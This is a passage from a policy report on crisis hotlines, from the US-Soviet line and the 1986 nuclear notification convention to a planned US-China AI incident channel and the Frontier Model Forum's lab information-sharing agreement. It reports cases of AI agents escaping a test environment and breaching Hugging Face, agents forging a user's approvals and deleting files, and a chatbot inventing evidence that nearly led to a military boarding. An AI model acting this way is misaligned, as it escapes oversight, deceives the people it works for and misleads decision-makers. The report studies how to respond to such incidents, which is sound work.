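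The September 1987 agreement gave the centers a narrower job. Some American commentators blamed the Reagan administration, but CIA reports from the talks describe the Soviet delegation as resisting a wider role, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023). The two countries agreed to send each other the missile-launch notices that the 1971 and 1972 agreements already required, keep their messages confidential, and meet at least once a year to discuss how the centers were working. Either side may also send other messages "as a display of good will". *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance) makes clear that the centers have no role in managing crises.

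The American center is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defense. According to *NRRC Watch Center*, a description of the office, the Americans staff it in three eight-hour shifts, follow written procedures, and always have a Russian-qualified officer on duty. The two sides test the line every two hours. TIME reported in 2023 that the American center has two backup sites and connects to Russia by both satellite and undersea cable.

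These officers have had plenty of practice. The American center exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year, and the United States and Russia later exchanged more than 25,000 notices under New START, their 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The treaties specify what each notice must contain, so an officer can send one without a minister's approval.

The United States used the goodwill clause on 11 September 2001. It was raising its forces to a high state of alert, which Russia might have taken as preparation for an attack. The military's own link to Moscow was down because a hijacked plane had hit the Pentagon. Although no treaty required a notice, the deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, therefore sent a message through the center explaining that the alert was "not directed at Russia".

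Gottemoeller and Zhukov compare this with a case from January 1995. Norwegian scientists told the Russian Foreign Ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the Defense Ministry, for reasons still unknown. Russian radar detected the rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that Norway's notice would have reached the right people if it had gone through the Russian risk reduction center. That is plausible because the center is in the Defense Ministry, but nobody can be sure without knowing where the original notice got lost.

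The centers have also carried messages outside their original subject. In 2013 Washington and Moscow began using them to exchange notices about cyber incidents. In October 2016 President Obama warned Vladimir Putin against using hackers to disrupt the American election. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists this as a use of the hotline, while other accounts say the message went through the risk reduction centers. Russia was acting deliberately, and neither channel was designed to stop deliberate acts.

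The United States and Russia kept using the line after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That year the United States sent 1,182 New START notices and received 891, roughly the usual numbers. The numbers fell after Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023. The United States kept sending notices alone until June, hoping that Russia would return, and officials told TIME that Russian notices would probably fall to less than a tenth of their 2019 level. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Even so, the Russian Foreign Ministry said that August that Russia still notified the United States of missile launches on a mutual basis, according to the state outlet RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

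The line and its staff stayed in place through a war in which the two governments were on opposite sides. But most of the information stopped being exchanged, because the other agreements that required it collapsed.

### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

Most of these notices did the sender little harm, but Chernobyl showed how a government behaves when an honest notice would be humiliating. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union told its neighbors nothing. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off radiation alarms, and the Swedes traced the contamination to the east. Moscow at first denied knowing of any accident, then published a few sentences about it that evening, nearly three days after the explosion.

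The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear energy, had issued voluntary guidelines for such notices the year before, but they made no difference. Governments then negotiated a binding Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in a few months, and it took effect in October 1986. A state must notify other states "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, of the nature, time and exact location of an accident that may spread radiation across a border. It must then send what it knows about the cause, the amount released and the weather, with updates as the emergency develops. Every party names a contact point that can be reached at all hours. The convention lets a state mark some of the information as confidential.

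Here too, the state that had the accident decides whether it must give notice, because the duty covers only releases that "could be of radiological safety significance" to another state. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Measurements pointed toward the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied responsibility and no country reported an accident. The levels over Europe were too low to harm anyone, so a government could argue that it had no duty to report. Japan did report the Fukushima accident in 2011, but that accident was being shown on television and Japan could hardly have hidden it.

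The convention is more useful than these cases suggest, because it sets out in advance whom officials should call and what they should say. But it has no inspectors or penalties, and much of the pressure to report exists because other countries can detect the radiation.

### China and the unanswered calls

China and the United States set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998. According to Elmgren and Koh, Beijing did not answer American calls on it after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island on 1 April 2001. The collision killed the Chinese pilot, and the American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan. China held the crew of 24 for eleven days, until ordinary diplomacy produced a carefully worded letter of regret, which the US ambassador delivered.

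The two countries already had a forum for this kind of accident. Under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998, their defense officials and officers meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The agreement commits them to consult, but it has no rules for encounters like those in the 1972 agreement and no emergency line. The two sides did not hold a special meeting about the collision until September, in Guam. The Americans had meanwhile restricted most other military contacts, so both sides treated talks as a favor they could withdraw.

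The United States and China added a defense telephone link in 2008. It appears to have helped at least once. In the autumn of 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly used the link to tell his counterpart that none was coming. However, a caller must normally give 48 hours' notice, so the link is better suited to planned conversations than to emergencies.

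In 2014 the United States and China agreed on rules of behavior for encounters at sea, and a year later they added a section on encounters in the air. The rules are not legally binding. They draw on the international collision regulations and on a code that 21 Pacific navies had adopted that spring, and the two sides were to review them every year. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer nevertheless came within about 45 yards of the USS Decatur in the South China Sea. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. Like the American figures for Soviet incidents, this count comes from only one side.

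In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China canceled the next round of the maritime meetings and two other series of military talks. It never formally suspended the telephone link, but as Elmgren and Koh explain, these cancellations made the link unusable in practice. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023, the US defense secretary immediately asked for a call, but his Chinese counterpart refused.

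In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to resume military talks. The maritime group met in Hawaii in April 2024, twenty months after the cancellation. Godek and Elmgren see the history of these meetings as evidence that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if it is regular, narrow and useful to both. This fairly describes the twenty-five years as a whole, but the meetings stopped when relations were at their worst.

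China does give notices to some states. Under agreements from 1996 and 1997, it exchanges military data with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan and allows inspections near their borders. It also exchanges missile-launch notices with Russia. However, Gottemoeller and Zhukov warn that Beijing is not used to routine communication without constant oversight by senior officials. A line like the one between Washington and Moscow, where duty officers talk every two hours, would therefore be a bigger change for China than a line that leaders use when they choose. In November 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

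### Whether an encounter agreement rewards recklessness

One objection to these arrangements is that a country that stages dangerous intercepts and is then offered talks on how to stop them may learn that intercepts get results. Pedrozo, who credits the 1972 agreement with nearly ending unsafe encounters between the American and Soviet navies, opposes a similar agreement with China partly for this reason. Both Cold War navies wanted the freedom to operate around the world, but China objects to American surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from its coast, and harasses surveillance ships to make them leave. In Pedrozo's view, better seamanship would not resolve that dispute. Beijing would use the annual meetings to demand an end to the surveillance, and it would gain the status of a naval equal by signing.

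According to American officials, Chinese officials also object to crisis lines and safety rules, comparing them to giving a seat belt to a speeding driver. They complain that if collisions near the Chinese coast become less dangerous, the United States can send more ships and planes there.

An agreement about conduct can leave the underlying claims alone, so the fear that it would concede disputed claims looks overstated. The 1972 agreement protected surveillance, and the American and Soviet navies discussed the 1988 Black Sea bumping while their governments still disagreed about the right of passage. The 2014 rules left each country's position on its rights at sea unchanged, and American surveillance continued.

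Pedrozo's other point has held up better. Both governments had signed the 2014 rules, but the Pentagon still reported more risky intercepts in the years before 2023. A rule or a review can correct a captain's mistake, but if a government orders its pilots to fly too close, they will keep doing so until it changes its mind.

### What separates the channels that states used from the idle ones

| Precedent | Trigger | Operator | Use in crisis | Cause of failure |
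|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | An emergency, as the leaders judge it | Technical staff, for heads of government | Wars of 1967 and 1973; 11 known Cold War episodes | Silent before the 1967 war; slow Soviet diplomatic cables |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Accidents and alarms that could risk nuclear war; some missile launches | None of its own; uses the hotline | No known notice of the 1979 or 1983 false alarm | The state at fault judges the risk |
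| Early Notification Convention, 1986 | Accidents that may spread significant radiation abroad | National contact points and the IAEA | Japan reported Fukushima in 2011; nobody reported the 2017 ruthenium release | The state at fault judges the significance; no penalties |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Events listed in treaties; goodwill messages | US State Department and Russian Defense Ministry, day and night | Explained the US alert of 11 September 2001 | Most notices ended with New START |
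| US-China leaders' hotline, 1998 | Leaders' choice | The leaders' offices | Calls unanswered in 1999 and 2001 | China chose not to answer |
| US-China maritime agreement, 1998 | Regular meetings | Defense officials and officers | Special meeting five months after the 2001 collision | No emergency line; China canceled talks in 2022 |
| US-China defense telephone link, 2008 | A request, normally 48 hours ahead | Defense ministries | Reportedly calmed a war scare in 2020; idle in 2022 and 2023 | China withheld contact to show displeasure |
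| US-China rules of behavior, 2014 | Any military encounter at sea or in the air | Ships' crews and pilots | Close passes continued | Non-binding; some passes were probably deliberate |

This record is incomplete because governments keep most crisis messages secret, and successful uses may never become public. It also covers few cases, and the American-Russian channels differ from the American-Chinese ones in many ways. Even so, some conditions recur.

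Regular use of a hotline matters more than good equipment. The risk reduction centers were ready in 2001 because their staff had been sending ordinary notices for thirteen years. Daily use also makes it harder for a government to stop answering, because it would have to break a habit and lose information it wants. By contrast, every call on the US-China telephone link was a political event, so refusing one was an easy way to express anger.

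The person who receives a notice must also be able to pass it on without waiting for permission. Norway's 1995 notice reached the Russian government but did no good, and in 1967 Kosygin had a fast link but a slow foreign ministry. Gottemoeller and Zhukov reduce the requirement to having someone who picks up and quickly sends the message to the right agencies. A Chinese duty officer who answered immediately but could not speak until the leadership had settled its position would not meet it.

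Notification requirements work when their triggers leave little room for judgment. States announce missile launches because there is little doubt about what counts as a launch. They have been much less forthcoming about accidents when the test is whether an accident "could" create a risk or be of "significance", because the state with the most to lose from giving notice also decides whether notice is due.

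Finally, states are more likely to send a notice when they want the other side to know. Johnson in 1967, Armitage in 2001 and Milley in 2020 were all reassuring a rival that might otherwise have feared an attack, and their messages made the United States safer. The Soviet Union had nothing comparable to gain by reporting the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. Some AI notices would be reassurances, such as a warning that a runaway military drone is not acting on orders. A developer reporting that its model broke out of a test, or that thieves have taken its weights, would be in a position much closer to the Soviet Union's after Chernobyl.

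## Setting up a channel between governments: the United States and China

In September 2026, after talking about AI on and off since 2024, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Each government described it in a single sentence, and neither has explained which events would justify an alert or who would receive one. They still have to make most of the decisions that will determine whether anyone uses the channel.

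### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on technology. The talks then stalled for a time, according to the commentator Wang Zhiyuan in *中美AI具体谈了什么* (2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

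In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement required little change from either government, because neither was known to be planning anything else. It included no inspections and no procedure for telling the other side if something went wrong.

President Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 revived the subject. Fudan University (2026) said the summit helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. American specialists were more guarded. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum run from Stanford University, called the promise of the newly announced consultation channels uncertain.

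On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed an alert system in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Bessent presented the system as a way of communicating, not as a treaty. The Chinese trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the talks "not bad" but did not say whether China accepted.

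Officials on both sides then played the idea down. China's foreign ministry referred questions about a hotline to other departments, and the commerce ministry confirmed only that the two countries had held a first formal dialogue on AI. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said the hotline was still a concept.

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments published their results within a day of each other. Both announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, the United States in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

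The two passages, which appear together in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly in wording. The White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese wrote "AI", and it promised the next meeting "by" November where they promised it "in" November. It also wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue, while the Chinese wrote that they had agreed to establish it. Both governments wrote that they had agreed to establish the channel, so it did not yet exist.

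Trump had announced the new name at the United Nations on 22 September, saying that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House said both leaders agreed to use it, while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American term. The difference is harmless as long as both names refer to the same technology, but it would cause trouble if an official took "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced models. That reading would leave out ordinary chatbots, which can also bring two countries close to a confrontation.

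### The cargo ship

An AI chatbot's error apparently almost led US troops to board a Chinese cargo ship in the spring of 2026. CNN reported on 18 September that an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command had used the chatbot to study the ship, which was in the Middle East during the American war with Iran. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found that it had no basis. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesman said he was not aware of the matter.

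Wang, who retells the story for Huxiu, suspects that it led to the channel, since Bessent made his proposal two days after CNN's report. Neither government has linked the ship to the channel. AI had been on the leaders' agenda since May, so the ship can hardly be the whole explanation.

The case is more useful as a test of the agreement, because it was a near miss that the United States would have had to admit to. Nobody boarded the ship, so an American official could reasonably have decided that there was no serious incident to report. If the boarding had gone ahead, the United States would have wanted to explain itself within the hour, but might not have known which channel to use. The Chinese text also mentions a planned memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication, separate from the AI channel. An AI error in a military operation could fall under both arrangements, or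 each office could assume that the other was handling it.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the channel on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He expected the two countries to set up a direct line to promptly alert each other to serious incidents involving their own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also expected them to exchange their best methods of testing advanced models before release. He added that "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

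Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control. It doesn't mention the channel. Trump, meanwhile, rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

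The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is much broader than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work. Humans were involved in the decision to board the cargo ship, and they disagreed about whether to believe the chatbot.

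It is unclear whether the AI dialogue promised for November took place as a separate meeting. On 24 November, the Chinese outlet Caixin still described it as set for that month in a caption to a column by Gilad Abiri. Abiri wanted the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The AI channel's slow progress since September is not yet a bad sign. The two leaders agreed in May to create a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts, and it first met, by video, about six months later, on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). At that pace, the AI channel would start working around March 2027.

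### What is public and what is not

The day after the summit, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Seven weeks later, a week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials still had not announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

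| Question | What officials have said | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Serious incidents" involving a country's own models; the US first proposed national security events | What counts as serious, and who decides |
| Operator | Bessent and He have led the talks | Which office on each side sends and receives alerts |
| Response time | Alerts should be prompt | Any deadline, for the alert or for the reply |
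| Duty to answer | Nothing | Whether there is one |
| Military incidents | The militaries will sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication | Whether it will cover AI |

Some of these gaps may be deliberate. Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account, that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specifics in November (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). The account is linked to Chinese state television, so its proposals are probably a fair guide to what Beijing would like. It calls for the two countries to agree on what a serious risk is and which incidents they must report, and for deadlines, required contents for reports, and some consequence for a country that fails to report.

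That arrangement is more demanding than anything the Americans have described, and it goes beyond the voluntary notices that Elmgren and Koh recommend. A deadline and a list of contents would work well in a voluntary channel, since officers work faster when they know what to write. Penalties would fit less well, because the obvious way to punish a country for withholding alerts is to withhold alerts in return, which would leave both countries without them.

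### Who answers, and how quickly

So far, the officials who negotiate tariffs are responsible for this subject. Wang points out that it would normally go to the State Department, and infers that Washington sees AI accidents mainly as a threat to markets and supply chains. The advantage of this arrangement is that Bessent and He can reach their presidents quickly. But trade negotiators meet by appointment, and may not be available if an alert arrives in the middle of the night.

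Elmgren and Koh would put the channel in civilian agencies, and the United States has two obvious candidates. The State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center already has officers on duty around the clock to send and receive notices, but their expertise is in missiles and Russian, and this channel would need people who know AI and Chinese. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation employs people who test advanced models, but it is not set up to handle emergencies. The best arrangement is probably for the State Department's center to staff the line and for the Commerce Department's center to keep specialists on call.

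China would face a similar choice. Its foreign ministry deals with other governments, while the Cyberspace Administration of China oversees the AI services that companies offer to the public. Whichever receives the alert must be able to reach someone in the other at any hour, because an AI alert that waits overnight in a foreign ministry would be as useless as Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch, which got lost between two Russian ministries.

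The channel should have separate deadlines for different kinds of reply. A duty officer can confirm within minutes that an alert has arrived, without consulting anyone, because doing so reveals nothing and commits the government to nothing. An initial answer, such as whether the recipient has seen the same problem on its own networks, may take hours, and an explanation may take weeks.

Confirming receipt of messages is the one duty that both governments should accept from the start. It would fit even Beijing's habit of supervising such contacts from the top, because a Chinese officer who can't discuss an incident before the leadership has taken a position could still press a key to confirm that a message had arrived. The sender would then know that any further silence was deliberate rather than the result of a technical failure.

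How fast the rest must happen depends on the incident. Ruhl imagined a runaway system that left the two powers only minutes to act. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents was slower, lasting from 8 to 13 July according to Huxiu, so a warning on the second day would still have been useful.

### Proving that an alert is genuine

A forged alert could do more harm than no alert. Someone posing as a Chinese duty officer could announce that a Chinese model had escaped and frighten American companies into shutting down their systems, or could cancel a real warning an hour after it arrived. AI has made voices and faces easy to fake, so recognizing an official on a phone or video call is no longer good evidence that the official is speaking.

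The incident itself may involve forgery. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, has collected cases in which AI agents faked a user's messages to make it look as if he had approved their actions. Other agents gave orders in a user's name to delete files. Agents that can do this inside a company could in principle also forge messages on a channel that runs through the company's or the government's ordinary email.

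The 1963 hotline handled a similar problem well. Each government used its embassy to deliver the coded tapes the other needed to read its messages. Both could therefore be confident about who was writing without revealing how they protected their other secrets. A modern channel could do the same with digital keys that diplomats carry by hand and with dedicated machines. The machines should not depend on the public internet, which would be unreliable while an AI system is breaking into networks. The Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, has promoted a similar system called CATALINK, which would let the leaders of nuclear states keep talking when normal communications have failed.

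Regular test messages would also help. Washington and Moscow test their line every two hours, and an officer who has exchanged thousands of routine messages with the same office can more easily notice an unusual one. The two sides could also require confirmation by a second route, such as a visit from the embassy, for alerts requesting drastic action.

None of this can show that an alert is true. It shows only that the other government sent it.

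### What the duty officer has to understand

An officer can handle missile notices with a form, but AI incidents vary much more. Thieves may have copied a model's weights, AI agents may be operating on the internet outside human control, or a chatbot may have reported a shipment of nuclear parts that doesn't exist. The officer who opens the alert will be the first person to consider whether the cause was a malfunction or a deliberate act.

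The officer has to know enough to ask whose model it is, whether it is still running, which systems it can reach and whether anyone can switch it off, but does not have to be able to diagnose the fault. The answers determine whom to call. If the agents are attacking a power company, the officer calls the people who protect the grid. If weights have been stolen, the officer calls the intelligence services and perhaps the other labs.

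The two countries will also need a common vocabulary in two languages. The American and Soviet navies had a table of signals, including one for a signal that was received but not understood. American and Chinese officials have not yet agreed on what to call AI. Godek and Elmgren put shared definitions first among the functions of their standing dialogue. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods could establish many of these definitions, because specialists who have compared tests know what the other side means when it calls a model dangerous.

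Rehearsals would show where the vocabulary fails. The July breach would make a good exercise because its facts are already public, so neither side would have to reveal anything new.

### Keeping the line open during a quarrel

The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so it is at risk if they collapse. The current tariff truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. The dialogue also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. "As long as you and I are in charge", Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, according to Ng, "we are never going to have a problem". A channel that works only while both men are in power and on good terms would be missing in the conditions it is meant for. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, was more encouraged by the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms. In an Associated Press story republished by ABC News, he said this suggested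 an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

China has canceled military talks to show its anger, most recently in 2022, and it will probably want to be able to do so again. The practical answer is to let it cancel meetings without shutting down the emergency channel. The September agreement makes this possible because it created both a dialogue, which meets on a schedule and makes news, and a channel, which should be silent most of the time. If the two governments keep them legally and physically separate, either one can call off a meeting in protest while the duty officers go on testing the line. Washington and Moscow have done much the same since 2022.

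Godek and Elmgren would combine notices and meetings in one standing dialogue. They are right that each improves the other, since a yearly review of past alerts would teach both sides to write better ones. But the channel should not depend on the meetings, even though the meetings can discuss its alerts.

A written promise to keep the line open would help a little, but the habit of daily traffic would probably help more.

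### What governments do not know about their own labs

A government can pass on only what it knows, and private companies build most of the systems in question. The July breach involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents, according to Huxiu. They set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and around 700 of them escaped their test environment. American officials could have warned China only after OpenAI had noticed the breach, understood it and told them. Any delay at the company delays the warning, however fast the duty officers are.

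The number of companies makes this harder. RAND counted 743 American and 438 Chinese AI companies in August 2026, and 19 percent of each group, about 140 in the United States and more than 80 in China, were building foundation models. Few of them are near the frontier, but a government that wants to hear about every dangerous model has to keep up with far more companies than the famous labs.

The channel would also have to screen out most incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience logged 1,664 cases of AI systems slipping out of control between February and 9 August 2026, including 306 in July, or about ten a day. Stanford University's yearly AI report lists 362 AI incidents for all of 2025, so the two counts clearly cover different things. On either count, most cases did no real damage and would have wasted a Chinese officer's time. Someone in each capital would have to pick out the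 few that matter, and would need detailed information from the companies to do so.

The channel may make companies less willing to supply that detail. Once it opens, an American lab that reports an accident to Washington must consider that part of the report may go to Beijing, and from there perhaps to a Chinese competitor. DeepSeek and Alibaba would have the same worry about reporting to Beijing. Both governments could reduce this worry by telling companies in advance exactly which facts they would pass on, and by passing on nothing else.

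Each country's laws determine whether companies have to report at all, and Elmgren and Koh regard those laws as weak on both sides. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that Washington may move slowly and that California could go first, building trust and writing rules for others to adopt. This is more plausible because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters there. California can require the reports that a channel to Beijing would need, although a state can't run the channel itself.

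### The case against the channel

American skeptics doubt that a country can confide in a rival while racing it. In June 2026 Bessent himself called China's getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. There was also tension around the May summit, despite its friendly tone. The United States had recently sanctioned Chinese satellite companies and oil refineries, and in a memo the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

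From that point of view, every alert gives Chinese intelligence useful information. An alert that a model's weights have been stolen reveals to Beijing that they are in circulation and might be for sale. An alert that a safeguard has failed describes a weakness that the developer may not have fixed. Even a polite follow-up question can be an attempt to learn how an American lab works. Chinese officials have the same reasons to be careful, and probably more, since the Americans accuse their side of stealing.

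This is a good argument for keeping alerts short and choosing carefully which ones to send, but a weaker one against having a channel, because each government decides what goes into its own messages. Some alerts also reveal very little. If American AI agents are already attacking Chinese servers, Chinese engineers can see the attack, and telling them it is an accident helps both countries more than keeping that secret. The American naval delegation of 1973 had orders to resist the same temptation to spy.

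The dispute over distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, is harder to keep out of the channel. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models. China's foreign ministry replied the next day that the country's progress came from its own efforts and told Washington to stop making groundless accusations. If the agreement counts the theft of a model as an incident, American officials will be tempted to count distillation too and to use the channel for complaints, and China would soon stop answering.

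Elmgren and Koh offer a workable rule that the channel should not be used to discuss what one state has clearly done to the other. The events of September suggest that both governments can accept such a rule. They met to discuss AI twelve days after the accusation and agreed on a channel within the week.

Export controls raise the same difficulty from the Chinese side. Beijing has consistently asked to reopen the American limits on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, kept those limits out of the September talks. Chinese officials may well ask why they should help make American AI safer while the United States tries to hold back theirs. But withholding alerts would be a poor way to apply pressure, because China would be giving up the warnings that the United States sends about American models.

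Wang describes a different Chinese worry, about who decides what must be reported. He argues that if one side writes the definition, the channel becomes a means of applying pressure at any time rather than a means of communication. His concern is reasonable, because the American proposal was for alerts about national security threats, and the United States has a long record of describing Chinese technology as such a threat. A short list of reportable events, agreed in advance and identical for both countries, would meet most of the objection. It would also suit Bessent, who says he wants a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity".

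The two governments are furthest apart on where the dialogue should lead. Kratsios welcomed it in September but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and said the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Yuyuan Tantian hopes for nearly the opposite, with consequences for countries that fail to report and a voice for many more countries. Both governments could accept an alert line between two duty offices, because it would not govern anything. But if Chinese negotiators insist on penalties, or American ones refuse to define an incident because a definition looks too much like a rule, the channel could go no further than the two governments' press releases.

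## Setting up a channel between companies: what the labs share now

Six American companies have a channel for warning one another about dangers in their most advanced models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that four of them founded in July 2023. This agreement is the closest AI developers have to an Incidents at Sea Agreement, although it leaves out much of what the two navies accepted in 1972. A group of other technology companies has proposed a second channel, and some labs have tested each other's models or published their own failures.

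### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and the legal protections with its members' lawyers and technical experts, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members may share three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards or make it malfunction. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and data poisoning, which means corrupting the material a model learns from.
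- Threats are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. A member might share who the attackers are, how they work, or the technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to build biological weapons.

The list does not include accidents. If a member's agents broke out of a test, the member could describe the flaw that let them out or the skill they had shown, since both would count as dangerous findings. But no category covers the breakout itself. The American and Soviet navies, by contrast, exchanged reports on every collision.

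Before the agreement existed, the Forum helped to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. The agreement made such notifications a standing arrangement. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Chris Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, described the agreement to Congress as a voluntary "side agreement" among all six members.

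According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a company that receives a warning may use it only for nine purposes, all tied to safety and security. It may repair its own systems, design tests, plan for emergencies or train its model to close a known safety gap. It may not use the warning to improve its model's general performance. This limit would be hard to enforce because the sender cannot see what a rival's engineers do with the warning.

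### What the members have shared

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, questions about biology or computer security that either a researcher or an attacker might ask. In May the Forum added that the exchanges had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

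These results are plausible, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others and a company loses little by passing it on. But the claim of success comes from the Forum, which runs the channel, and the Forum has not said how many notices companies have sent or described a case in which one company's warning led another to fix something. Participants in the naval agreement at least described particular complaints and what happened next. The Forum promised more updates "over the coming months", but by September its *Publications* page listed no new progress report.

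The text of the agreement is also unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether a member ever has to share anything, how soon, or whether it can warn some members but not others. It is unclear whether the agreement covers unreleased models, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an internal evaluation. It is also not public whether the other five members heard about that attack before everyone else.

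Keeping the notices confidential is reasonable, because a published collection of jailbreaks would help attackers. That reason does not apply to the rules for sending notices. The 1972 agreement was public, even though the annual meetings were private.

### Who is outside

The most prominent American developer outside the Forum is Elon Musk's xAI. In May 2026 it agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine its models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The US government could therefore learn of a danger in an xAI model that the Forum's members do not know about.

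No Chinese developer belongs to the Frontier Model Forum either. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are absent mainly for political reasons, since they would probably meet the Forum's technical requirement. Members must be able to show that they have the expertise and resources to develop or widely deploy frontier models (*Annual Report FY24 FY25*, 2025).

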